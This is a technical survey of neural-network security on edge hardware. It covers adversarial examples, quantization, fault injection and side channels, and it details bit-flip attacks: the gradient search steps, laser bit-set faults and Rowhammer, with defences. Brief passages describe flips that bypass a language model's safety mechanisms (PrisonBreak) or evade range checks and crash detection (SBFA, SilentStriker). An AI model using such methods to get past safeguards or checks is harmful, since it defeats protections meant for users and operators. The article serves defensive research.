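# Security assessment of neural networks on edge and embedded hardware: algorithmic and physical robustness

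## What robustness tests measure and what an edge device exposes

An edge device is a computer that processes data where it is collected instead of sending it to a data centre. The smallest are microcontrollers, single chips with a processor and often less than a megabyte of working memory, which are used in sensors, appliances and wearables. Others are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a developer can reconfigure after manufacture, and accelerators, chips built for neural network arithmetic. Many of these devices now run neural networks, for instance to recognise a spoken word or detect a person in front of a camera.

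An attacker can make a neural network on an edge device fail by feeding it a misleading input. An attacker can also target the hardware by changing the network's stored parameters, causing errors in the processor's calculations, or working out the network's secrets from the chip's power consumption. Algorithmic robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when an attacker can change only its inputs. Physical robustness is how well a deployed model keeps its correct behaviour and its secrets when an attacker can disturb or measure the hardware.

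Research on misleading inputs is by far the larger body of work. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts it at more than 3,000 papers. For machine learning on microcontrollers (TinyML), *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found about 347 publications on models, hardware and software between 2015 and 2023, and only 9 on security. This matters because a neural network is a mathematical abstraction, but a device runs it in particular software on particular hardware, as the French research institute CEA-Leti explains in *Evaluating the robustness of embedded neural network models* (2024). Testing the abstraction does not test the software or the hardware.

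### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an image change too small for a person to see could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence. The problem persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) claims that small changes can fool most convolutional networks, which are widely used in image recognition.

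To turn this into a test, an evaluator fixes a limit on the change. Write x for the input, y for its correct label, δ for the change, and W for the network's weights, the numbers that training has set. A common limit is that no single component of δ may exceed a small number ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Croce and colleagues set ε at 8/255, so each colour value of each pixel may move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is then the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the limit:

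$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+\delta;\,W)=y\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

Nobody can test every possible change to an input, and computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard (intractable in general) even for a network with one layer. Evaluators therefore run strong attacks and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The RobustBench leaderboard runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. One of its leading entries, from March 2021, classified 92.23% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 66.56% under attack.

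How well an attack works depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute which small change to the input raises the error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and often builds the adversarial example on a substitute network in the hope that it transfers to the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that their hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against the weaker black-box and transfer attacks. The scores are old, but the gap between them matters for any device that can leak its weights, because an attacker who obtains the weights can use white-box attacks.

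The same paper supplied the formula on which much of the field has relied since. With L as the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, the quantity of interest is

$$\rho(W)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,W)\Big]$$

The attacker maximises over δ alone. The formula treats W as a constant, which the developer chooses during training by minimising ρ and nobody changes afterwards. It has no variable for the program that computes the prediction, because it assumes that the program always computes the network's output correctly.

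Croce and colleagues define the threat model by the set of allowed input changes. They admit only networks with a fully deterministic forward pass, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, because randomness can make standard attacks fail without making the model safer. A chip under physical attack doesn't meet this condition, because a fault can change the output in one run and not the next.

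### From a trained network to a working device

Developers almost never train a network on the device that will run it. Google's instructions for microcontrollers describe the usual process. The developer trains a small model on an ordinary computer, converts it to a compact file format, turns the file into a C byte array, compiles the array into the device's program, and runs the model with a small software library called LiteRT for Microcontrollers. *EdgeMark* (2025) notes that LiteRT was called TensorFlow Lite until recently.

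Conversion usually includes quantization, which replaces floating-point weights with small integers and a shared scale factor. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted. A real number r becomes an integer q, and the device recovers an approximation of r from q:

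$$q=\text{round}\!\left(\frac{r}{\text{scale}}\right)+Z,\qquad r\approx\text{scale}\times(q-Z)$$

The zero-point Z is the integer that represents the real number 0. If r is within the range that the integers cover, the rounding error is at most half the scale. *Training Integer-Only Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) states this bound for the same scheme.

The damage from a one-bit error in a stored weight depends heavily on which bit changes. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* restricts weights to the integers from −127 to 127 and sets Z to 0. If the largest weight in a layer has magnitude 0.635, the scale is 0.635/127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.2374 then becomes round(47.48) = 47, and the device uses 47 × 0.005 = 0.235, an error of 0.0024. The device stores 47 as the byte 00101111. If the lowest bit changes, the byte becomes 46 and the weight falls only to 0.230. If the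 highest bit changes, the byte becomes −81, because that bit has the value −128 in a signed integer, and the weight falls to −0.405.

Z matters for activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. For activations between 0 and 6, the scale is 6/255 and Z is −128, so 0 maps to −128 and 6 maps to 127. During inference, when the network turns an input into a prediction, the processor multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights, adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator, and multiplies the sum by a precomputed constant to bring it back to 8 bits.

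Memory size determines where a device stores the network's weights. In Intel's *AN 1011* (2025), a guide to running small models on FPGAs, the image classifier LeNet compiles to an array of 660,296 bytes. One of the microcontroller boards that Huckelberry and colleagues list has 340 kilobytes of working memory and 1 megabyte of storage, so the array would fit in storage but not in working memory. On a chip like this, the weights stay in flash, the permanent memory that also holds the program, and the processor reads them from there at every inference. Phones and larger boards load the weights into DRAM, their main memory, which holds gigabytes. Most FPGAs have no permanent memory. Tajik and Ganji (2020) explain in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks* that a separate chip stores the circuit configuration, including the network, and the FPGA loads it at every power-on.

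*TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020) describes a runtime library whose interpreter carries out the network's operations one after another and keeps all intermediate results in a single block of working memory, the arena. When the interpreter finishes, it returns control to the application, which reads the output from the arena. On a microcontroller, the application, library and weights together make up the firmware, the device's whole permanent program.

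Even without an attacker, this chain makes it less safe to assume that the program is fixed and correct. Google's specification allows hardware results that are not bit-exact, so a device that works as designed may give slightly different numbers from those the developer saw in testing.

### Who can reach which part

An attacker may own an edge device, whereas the operator of a cloud service keeps the machine in a locked building and exposes only a query interface. Tajik and Ganji give the example of a competitor who buys a self-driving car and then has unlimited time with the accelerator inside it. Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the device physically or over its network. From these two surveys, one can work out what each attacker can access.

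| Part | Where it sits | Who can reach it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensor and input buffer | Anyone who controls what the sensor picks up |
| Weights | Flash on a microcontroller, DRAM on larger boards, an external chip for most FPGAs | A person holding the device, through an open debug port or by disturbing the memory; on some DRAM machines, other software on the same machine |
| Runtime library and application | Firmware | Anyone who can write new firmware; a person who disturbs the processor while it runs |
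| Intermediate results | Working memory | A person with an open debug port, or with equipment to disturb the chip |
| Processor or accelerator | The chip itself | A person holding the device; on a shared cloud FPGA, another customer on the same chip |
| Update channel | Network connection | The manufacturer, and a network attacker if the device does not check what it receives |
| Power use and electromagnetic emission | Supply lines and the space around the chip | Anyone close enough to measure them |

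A debug port is a connector that developers use to load and inspect programs. Manufacturers can lock it but sometimes forget to. Huckelberry and colleagues report that reading memory through an unlocked port is usually very easy on hobbyist devices and on products whose makers treated security as an afterthought.

The surveyors also rated the severity of attacks on a ten-point industry scale, giving adversarial examples 4.2, fault injection 5.7 and tampering with model updates 7.5. They used a general-purpose formula and their own judgement of what each attack requires, so the decimals mean little. Still, adversarial examples, the subject of most of the robustness literature, tied for the lowest score on their list.

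### Faults, side channels and the two kinds of attack

Fault injection means disturbing a chip so that it stores or computes something wrong. Methods include a brief dip in the supply voltage, an irregular clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse, a laser, and Rowhammer, which flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly activating neighbouring memory rows from software. Evaluators describe the result with a fault model, a precise statement such as "one chosen bit is read as 1" or "one instruction is not executed". In side-channel analysis, the attacker measures power use, electromagnetic emission or timing without disturbing the computation, and infers secrets from how these measurements vary with the data and operations on the chip.

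Both techniques come from attacks on cryptographic chips that aimed to recover the secret key. Tajik and Ganji describe how an attacker injects faults into an encryption and recovers the key from the faulty output. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), a paper on embedded neural networks, cites Biham and Shamir's 1997 paper on that method.

A neural network gives an attacker more to steal than a cipher does. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key, and an almost correct key is useless. A network's structure and weights are both worth stealing, and the device sometimes also stores training data such as fingerprints. Tajik and Ganji point out that the attacker doesn't need exact weights, because imprecise ones can still reproduce the original's outputs. They also warn that the natural fault tolerance often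 attributed to neural networks depends on architecture, size and training, and that small networks that fit on a microcontroller may lack it.

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, make a useful distinction between API-based and implementation-based attacks. API-based attacks treat the model as an algorithm behind an interface. The attacker works with pairs of inputs and outputs, plus knowledge of the internals in the white-box case. Implementation-based attacks exploit flaws in the software or hardware that runs the model, or particular features of the device. This distinction is independent of the one between white-box and black-box attacks, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a white-box attacker in the RobustBench sense knows every weight but cannot change any of them, while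 an attacker with a voltage glitcher may corrupt the computation without knowing anything about the weights.

Dumont and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most research concerned API-based attacks. Research on models that run on the device itself may now be more mixed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks and about a quarter concerned theft of intellectual property. The review covers phones and other larger devices as well as microcontrollers, so the two statements describe somewhat different literature.

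### One expression for both budgets

An adversary budget limits how much an attacker can change in a test. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the budget ε limits changes to the input. Dumont and colleagues, following earlier work on attacks against stored weights, limit changes to the weights instead. Their attacker replaces the weights W with altered weights W′ to maximise the loss over a small set of unmodified inputs, and W′ can differ from W in at most S bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance (HD).

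The two fit into one expression. The combination is this text's own, and neither group wrote it in this form:

$$R(\varepsilon,S)=\max_{W'\,:\,\mathrm{HD}(W',W)\le S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,W')\Big]$$

Read from the outside in, the formula describes an attacker who first picks a set of altered weights within the bit budget and then, for each input separately, picks the most harmful change within the input budget. R is the resulting average loss. If L counts errors (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), R(ε, 0) is 1 minus robust accuracy.

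An input-only evaluation therefore reports the case S = 0. With ε = 0, the expression reduces to the weight attack of Dumont and colleagues, except that they sum over a few inputs instead of averaging over all of them. A larger budget only adds options for the attacker, so R(ε, S) can never be smaller than R(ε, 0). An exact input-only result is thus the most favourable value a device could have, and it doesn't show how fast R rises as S grows from zero. R can rise steeply. In simulation, *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) reduced an image classifier to random guessing by changing 13 bits out of 93 million.

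The order of the two maxima depends on what we assume about the fault. With the maximum over the weights outermost, a single alteration has to serve for all inputs, which fits a change that stays in memory. Some faults are transient, as in the laser experiments of Dumont and colleagues, where the stored weight was unchanged and only the copy that the processor was reading at that moment was corrupted. An attacker who can aim a new fault at every inference can choose W′ separately for each input. The outer maximum then moves inside the average, and R can only rise or stay the same. An evaluator therefore has to know which kind of fault applies to interpret R.

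The budget S also overstates what an attacker can do, because it allows any S bits to change in either direction, while a real fault injection method can make only some of those changes. The laser in that study could turn a 0 into a 1 but had no effect on a bit that was already 1.

The closest precedent for such a joint measure is *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), in which Tsai, Hsu and colleagues argued that testing inputs alone or weights alone can give a false sense of security. They bounded how far a network's output can shift when an attacker changes both. For an attack on the input and one hidden layer, the bound has one term for the input budget, one for the weight budget, and a third containing their product. The bound for the combined attack is therefore larger than the sum of the two separate bounds. The damage in practice may be smaller than this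 worst-case bound, but the extra term is a reason not to run the two tests separately and add up the results.

The weight changes that Tsai and colleagues tested differ in kind from bit errors, though, so a good score under one is weak evidence about the other. They let every weight in a layer change by a small real number, and tested four-layer networks on handwritten digits. A bit error leaves almost all weights alone but may shift one by half its range, as in the jump from 0.235 to −0.405. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) also reports that the pattern of random bit errors differs markedly from small uniform or Gaussian noise.

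The combined expression does not count faults in the program or corrupted intermediate results in the arena. An instruction skip, a fault that makes the processor behave as if one instruction were missing, may cause the network to lose an activation function or leave a loop too early. The weights remain intact, so HD(W′, W) is 0, as it would be in a fault-free run. The same is true when only intermediate results are corrupted. An evaluator could sensibly extend W to include the stored scales and zero-points, since one wrong scale shifts every weight that shares it, but this kind of extension cannot cover the instructions.

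The other omission is the loss of secrets. R measures wrong answers, and a device that leaks its weights through its power consumption still gives right ones. R does capture part of the harm indirectly, because it assumes a white-box attacker and so includes the loss of accuracy an attacker could cause with stolen weights. A black-box test leaves this out. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of more than 64% under black-box attack and 46% under white-box attack. But the expression has no term for the theft of the model itself or for the user's privacy. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns language models that run on edge hardware, where the secrets at stake are the user's prompts and the model's replies, which are not in W.

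## How a few changed weight bits can disable a network

Neural networks usually tolerate small errors in their weights. Developers rely on this when they round weights to 8 bits or delete the least useful ones to save memory. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo et al., 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. An attacker who picks the right bits can do much more damage with far fewer changes, and in some networks can do so by changing a single bit.

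### Why some bits matter more than others

Suppose a device stores a weight as the 8-bit integer 5 with a scale of 0.01, so the weight is 0.05. As in the earlier example, a flip changes the weight by the bit's place value times the scale. The top two bits have place values of −128 and 64. If the top bit flips, the integer becomes −123 and the weight becomes −1.23. This change of 1.28 is the largest that a single flip can cause, and is half the range that the byte covers.

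Floating-point weights have no such limit. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, 8 exponent bits that encode an integer e, and 23 fraction bits m. Its value is

$$v=(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-127}\times 1.m$$

A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so e is 122, or 01111010 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, e rises by 128 to 250, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷. A weight that large dominates everything else the layer adds up.

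| Format of the weight 0.05 | Bit that flips | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | Lowest | 0.04 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | Second highest | 0.69 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | Highest | −1.23 |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.05, with a change of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | −0.05 |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 0.10 |
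| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |

Hong and colleagues measured how flipping a single weight bit affected 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In 18 of the networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable, mainly to flips of the top exponent bit. In most of the networks, the worst flip removed over 90% of the accuracy.

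For five networks they also counted the harmful flips by direction, and every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. Any weight with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and changing that bit to 1 can make the weight huge. Turning a 1 into a 0 elsewhere in the exponent only makes the weight smaller. About half of the weights were safe because of ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, since a huge negative weight usually produces a negative value. The nineteenth network used an activation function that lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable.

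These were software simulations. Hong and colleagues tested every bit only in their eight smallest networks. In the largest ones, they flipped only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights, so they may have undercounted. They also simulated their Rowhammer tests, using a database of bit flips in 12 memory set-ups.

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, compared number formats under real faults. They wrote the weights of four image classifiers to a memory chip, applied a single electromagnetic pulse, read the damaged weights back and ran the networks on a separate graphics processor. The pulse corrupted between 6% and 7.5% of the bits in every format. In the 32-bit networks, about 1.3% of the weights turned into the code for "not a number", which spreads through later calculations, and accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. The 8-bit networks generally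 kept far more of their accuracy. The abstract gives a figure of around 70% after the pulse for the 8-bit version of VGG-11, a comparatively large network, but this must be approximate because the undamaged network had 68.2%.

The experiment may make the integer format look more robust than it is. The pulse often left the bytes 11111110 and 11111111, which Breier and colleagues interpret as maximum weights. In the signed 8-bit format that they describe, however, these bytes stand for −2 and −1. The pulse would then have set many integer weights close to zero, which is roughly what a developer does when deleting unneeded weights. A fault that wrote other bytes might do more harm.

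### Searching for the most damaging bits

Since a random flip rarely harms an 8-bit weight enough to matter, an attacker has to find the few bits that do. Rakin, He and Fan introduced the standard search in *Bit-Flip Attack*. The attacker needs a copy of the network and a small batch of sample images, by default 256 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The search then repeats these steps:

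1. Run the batch through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight bit, which estimates how fast the loss would rise if the bit's value rose.
2. In each layer, pick the bit whose gradient has the largest magnitude. Flip it, measure the loss on the batch, and restore it.
3. Compare the losses from all the layers, and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.
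4. Stop if the accuracy has fallen far enough. Otherwise return to step 1 with the altered network.

The sample images need no labels, because the attack measures the loss against the undamaged network's own outputs.

The gradient of a bit follows from its place in the byte. If b₀ to b₇ are the bits of an 8-bit weight w, then

$$w=\text{scale}\times\Big(-128\,b_7+\sum_{i=0}^{6}2^i b_i\Big)$$

and differentiating gives

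$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}=2^i\,\text{scale}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\ \ (i\le 6),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_7}=-128\,\text{scale}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Within any one weight, the top bit therefore has the largest gradient. But a bit can only move from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and sometimes it already has the harmful value. Rakin and colleagues handle this with a mask m, where ⊕ means "exclusive or" and b̂ is the bit after the attack:

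$$m=b\oplus\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sign}(\nabla_b L)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big),\qquad \hat b=b\oplus m$$

A 0 with a positive gradient becomes 1, a 1 with a negative gradient becomes 0, and all other bits stay the same. For the earlier example weight of 0.05, if lowering the weight would raise the loss, the rule flips the top bit and the weight becomes −1.23. If raising the weight would raise the loss, the top bit is already at its harmful value, so the best remaining choice is to flip the bit worth 64, which changes the weight to 0.69.

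The rule resembles the fast gradient sign method, a basic way to make adversarial examples. As Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and adds a small amount of noise in that direction:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This method changes the whole input in one step, whereas the bit search changes one bit and then recomputes the gradients. The bit search is closer in this respect to another attack that Khalid and colleagues describe, the Jacobian saliency map attack, which repeatedly changes the most sensitive parts of an input and is designed to change as few as possible. The bit search also needs the trial runs in step 2 more than an input attack would, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and a bit flip can move a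 weight by half its range.

An attacker who makes a separate adversarial example for every image can bring accuracy down to 0%, because each example only has to fool the network on one input. The same flipped bits have to work on all inputs, so Rakin and colleagues aimed to reduce the network to random guessing, which gives 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10.

In the result mentioned earlier, flipping 13 chosen bits out of the 93 million in the weights of the classifier ResNet-18 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%. Larger networks were no safer. Eleven flips disabled ResNet-50, which has 204 million weight bits. On CIFAR-10, storing weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference.

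The simulation assumed that the attacker knew all the weights and gradients and could flip any chosen bit in either direction, as often as necessary. Real memory does not allow every such flip, so the search in *DeepHammer* (2020) skips any bit that the target memory cannot flip in the required direction.

### Why early layers often matter most

In convolutional networks, the search tends to choose bits in layers near the input. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) recorded the layer of each flip and the resulting loss of accuracy. In VGG-11, the first layer received 22% of the flips and accounted for 51% of the accuracy loss. In ResNet-20, the first seven layers received half of the flips and accounted for 73% of the loss. Rakin and colleagues found that twenty flips in the first layer of VGG-16 alone reduced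 its CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 10%, whereas twenty in the last layer left it at 85%.

The reason is partly these layers' position and partly their structure. An error near the input passes through all the later layers, which can amplify it. A convolutional layer also slides a small grid of weights across the image, so one wrong weight disturbs the entire map of values that the layer passes on.

In a fully connected layer, each weight directly affects only one neuron, through one input. Hector and colleagues trained a network with four such layers on handwritten digits and found the largest gradients near the output. The search chose flips only in the last layer. When they trained the same network with a larger learning rate (the size of each training step), 56% of the flips were in the second layer and none were in the first. A network's weak points therefore depend on its training as well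 as its design.

The search can also miss an attack that needs fewer bit flips. Hector and colleagues added one convolutional layer in front of a network's fully connected layers, and the standard search still selected bits in the last layer. Restricting the search to the new first layer reduced accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips. But in the original network, restricting it to the first layer took about 40 more flips to reduce accuracy to 50%.

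The formula for the gradients helps to explain why the search goes wrong. For the weight between neuron i and neuron j in the next layer, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,j}}=a_i\,\rho_j,\qquad \rho_j=\phi'(o_j)\sum_k w_{j,k}\,\rho_k$$

Here a_i is the output of neuron i, o_j is the sum that enters neuron j, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and ρ is an error signal that travels backwards from the output. Because ρ_j contains the weights of the following layer, a flip near the output can change the gradients of all earlier layers. After ten flips in the last layer, the gradients in the convolutional layer had risen sharply. But the search evaluates only one flip ahead, so at the start it cannot detect that several flips near the input would work better together. The version in *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) tries combinations, but only when no single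 flip raises the loss.

A failed search for damaging bit flips is therefore weak evidence of safety. In terms of R(ε, S) from the previous section, an attack gives only a lower bound on the damage possible with S flips. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) instead aims to prove what flips can and cannot do, for biases as well as weights.

### The high-precision numbers in a quantized network

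Biases matter because an "8-bit" network is rarely 8-bit throughout. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each of its sums, and common software for small devices stores it as a 32-bit integer. Its scale is the product of the weight scale and the input scale. With a weight scale of 0.01 and inputs between 0 and 6, the bias scale is 0.01 × 6/255, or about 0.000235. Flipping the bit worth 2¹⁵, or any of the 16 bits above it, then shifts the bias by at least 7.7, which is more than the layer's entire output range of 0 to 6. A single flip in a weight with this scale changes the weight by at most 1.28.

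Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped random bits in six convolutional networks and measured the squared change in each network's raw output scores. A flip in a typical bias array had 65 to 12,000 times the effect of a flip in a typical weight array. In ResNet-18, the median flip in a high-precision number lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in an 8-bit weight did not lower it. The test with 100 random flips covered only the weights, so its result may not apply to flips elsewhere in a network.

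The CoarseHammer attack targets a network's small high-precision arrays and can use a flip in any of their bits. The attacker must know the network's structure but doesn't need its weights, gradients or sample data. In simulations where every flip landed in a target array, at least 81.5% of runs on each of ten models reduced accuracy to chance, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. Three of the models are small enough for microcontrollers: a speech-command recogniser with 22,600 parameters and two image classifiers with 77,700 and 211,000. In the six convolutional networks, 8-bit arrays held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, so in some small networks up to a tenth of all bits may be in the sensitive high-precision arrays.

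### Transformers and language models

A single flipped bit can disable a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, even though transformers have far more weights, and so more redundancy, than the classifiers of 2019. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) showed this in *SBFA* for seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Models of this size fit on phones and larger edge boards but not on microcontrollers. In a 16-bit floating-point format, one flip reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on both a four-way multiple-choice test and a test of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. These scores are below chance, presumably because the damaged models no longer gave valid answers.

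Their search adds a condition. The altered weight must stay between the smallest and largest weights in its layer, so that a simple range check won't notice it. For a weight of 0.5 in a layer that runs from −1 to 1, flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit float would give 32,768 and break the rule, whereas flipping the sign gives −0.5 and is allowed. The search ranks each weight by

$$\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big|\times\max_{b}|\Delta w_b|$$

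where Δw_b is the change from flipping bit b, and the maximum covers only flips that obey the rule. It then tries the 100 highest-ranked candidates on the model itself.

In the 8-bit versions, one flip among the quantized weights was enough in 11 of 14 cases. When Guo and colleagues also allowed flips in the biases and normalization weights that the software keeps in floating point, one flip was enough in all 14. This fits what Abumandour and colleagues found in their four language models. These results assume the usual attacker, who knows every weight and can flip any bit. Guo and colleagues also report the best of three runs, scored on 100 questions.

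Random errors can also break language models, though rarely. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits in an 8-bit model with 125 million parameters. The model's ability to predict text collapsed in 26 of 500 trials, and the researchers traced some of these collapses to a single bit.

Other attackers want the model to keep working, or at least to appear to work. In *SilentStriker* (2025), 50 bit flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit model with 32 billion parameters to below 10%, while its text remained almost as natural as before. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, that needed fewer than 25 flips to bypass a language model's safety mechanisms. A device that checks only for crashes or garbled output would miss both attacks.

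Vulnerability differs between transformers too. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In quantized versions of these models, naively chosen flips barely changed the robot's actions, but flips chosen by a gradient-based search reduced task success to zero. The number of flips needed varied about a hundredfold between architectures. In vision transformers, an attacker may also be able to use the quantization scales, as *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) cites a targeted attack of this kind.

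### Defences built into the model

Low precision is itself a defence, and Hong and colleagues tested it on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. In floating point, 49% of the network's parameters were vulnerable to a single bit flip, but none were in an 8-bit version, which was 99.0% accurate compared with 99.2% for the original. That version stored all parameters in 8 bits, whereas devices that follow the common quantization scheme keep biases in 32 bits. The test also allowed only one flip, and Rakin and colleagues showed in the same year that a short series of chosen flips disables 8-bit networks.

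Binarization goes further and restricts weights to −1 and 1, so a flip changes a weight by at most 2. In the LeNet-5 test, 1% of the parameters remained vulnerable, mostly in the last layer or in the first, which stayed in higher precision. Accuracy dropped to 98.4%, but the test used a digit classifier, so it gives little evidence of how much accuracy would drop on harder tasks. Binarization may also help less against random faults than it appears to. Breier and colleagues cite radiation tests in which a binary network on an FPGA was 39% less sensitive to faults than a full-precision one, but a slightly larger share of its faults caused misclassifications.

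Another approach is to limit activations, so that a huge weight cannot produce a huge signal. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which caps values at 6, in a trained AlexNet image classifier. The share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 40%. When they set each layer's cap at the largest value seen in normal operation, accuracy didn't fall and 5% of the weights remained vulnerable. Abumandour and colleagues found that range limits didn't change CoarseHammer's success rate in any of the six convolutional networks, because 8-bit inference already clips activations at nearly the same bounds.

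Weight clipping limits the size of the weights, usually during training. A top-bit flip always moves an 8-bit weight by 128 steps, and the largest weight in the layer determines the size of a step. Hector and colleagues examined a public VGG-11 model in which each layer had one weight with a magnitude near 3 and all others were close to zero. A step was therefore about 3/127 = 0.024, and a top-bit flip moved a near-zero weight by about 3. Ten flips disabled this model, compared with an average of about 56 when Hector and colleagues ran the original code. Clipping such outliers makes the steps smaller. It helps less if training shrinks all the weights together, because a flip is then just as large relative to the other weights. Clipping can also reduce accuracy if the network needs its large weights.

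Developers can also expose a network to bit errors during training. Rakin and colleagues adapted adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones. For each batch, they minimised the combined loss of the normal network and a copy in which their search had flipped one bit. This did not make the network more robust, and they argue that some vulnerable bits among the 93 million will always be left uncovered by training. The 2021 paper *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports more success from combining such training with weight clipping, against both random errors and those chosen by an attacker.

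Updating the weights after deployment doesn't protect a network either. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the victim network for 50 rounds while CoarseHammer flipped up to four bits per round. Four of the six convolutional networks fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the other two fell from over 94% to 16% and 25% on average. Each update would force a gradient-based search to start again but doesn't change the location of the biases.

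A more selective option is to protect only the most sensitive parameters. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that, in a model that outputs the robot's action directly, protecting 3% to 5% of the weights substantially raised the number of flips an attacker needed. For networks with 32-bit biases, the CoarseHammer findings suggest protecting the biases too, although a search limited to the weights would never select them.

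## Changing weights on real hardware

Most of the searches described so far assume the attacker can flip any bit in either direction, but real attack methods are more limited. A laser aimed at flash memory can turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse, an electromagnetic pulse corrupts many bytes at once, and Rowhammer flips only physically weak memory cells. The methods also differ in how long the changes last and whether the attacker needs physical access to the device.

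### Lasers and flash memory

Dumont and colleagues were the first to use a laser for this kind of bit-flip attack on a 32-bit Cortex-M microcontroller, a type of chip common in small devices. The chip's 128 kilobytes of flash memory held the network's 8-bit weights.

A flash cell stores a bit as charge in a transistor. To read the bit, the chip compares the current through the transistor with a reference, and treats a current above the reference as a 1. A laser pulse creates extra current in the transistor it hits. If the pulse arrives during a read, the total exceeds the reference and the chip reads a 1 whatever the cell holds. Dumont and colleagues call this a bit-set fault. The charge in the cell stays the same, so the next read without a pulse gives the correct value.

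Bit-sets harm positive weights far more than negative ones. In the earlier example with a scale of 0.01, setting the top bit of the weight 0.05 turns it into −1.23, as a flip would. The device stores −0.05 as 11111011, where the top bit is already 1. Setting the only 0, the bit worth 4, changes the weight to −0.01. A byte with all its bits set stands for the integer −1, so bit-sets can only move a negative weight towards zero. An attacker who wants large errors must therefore target weights that are zero or positive.

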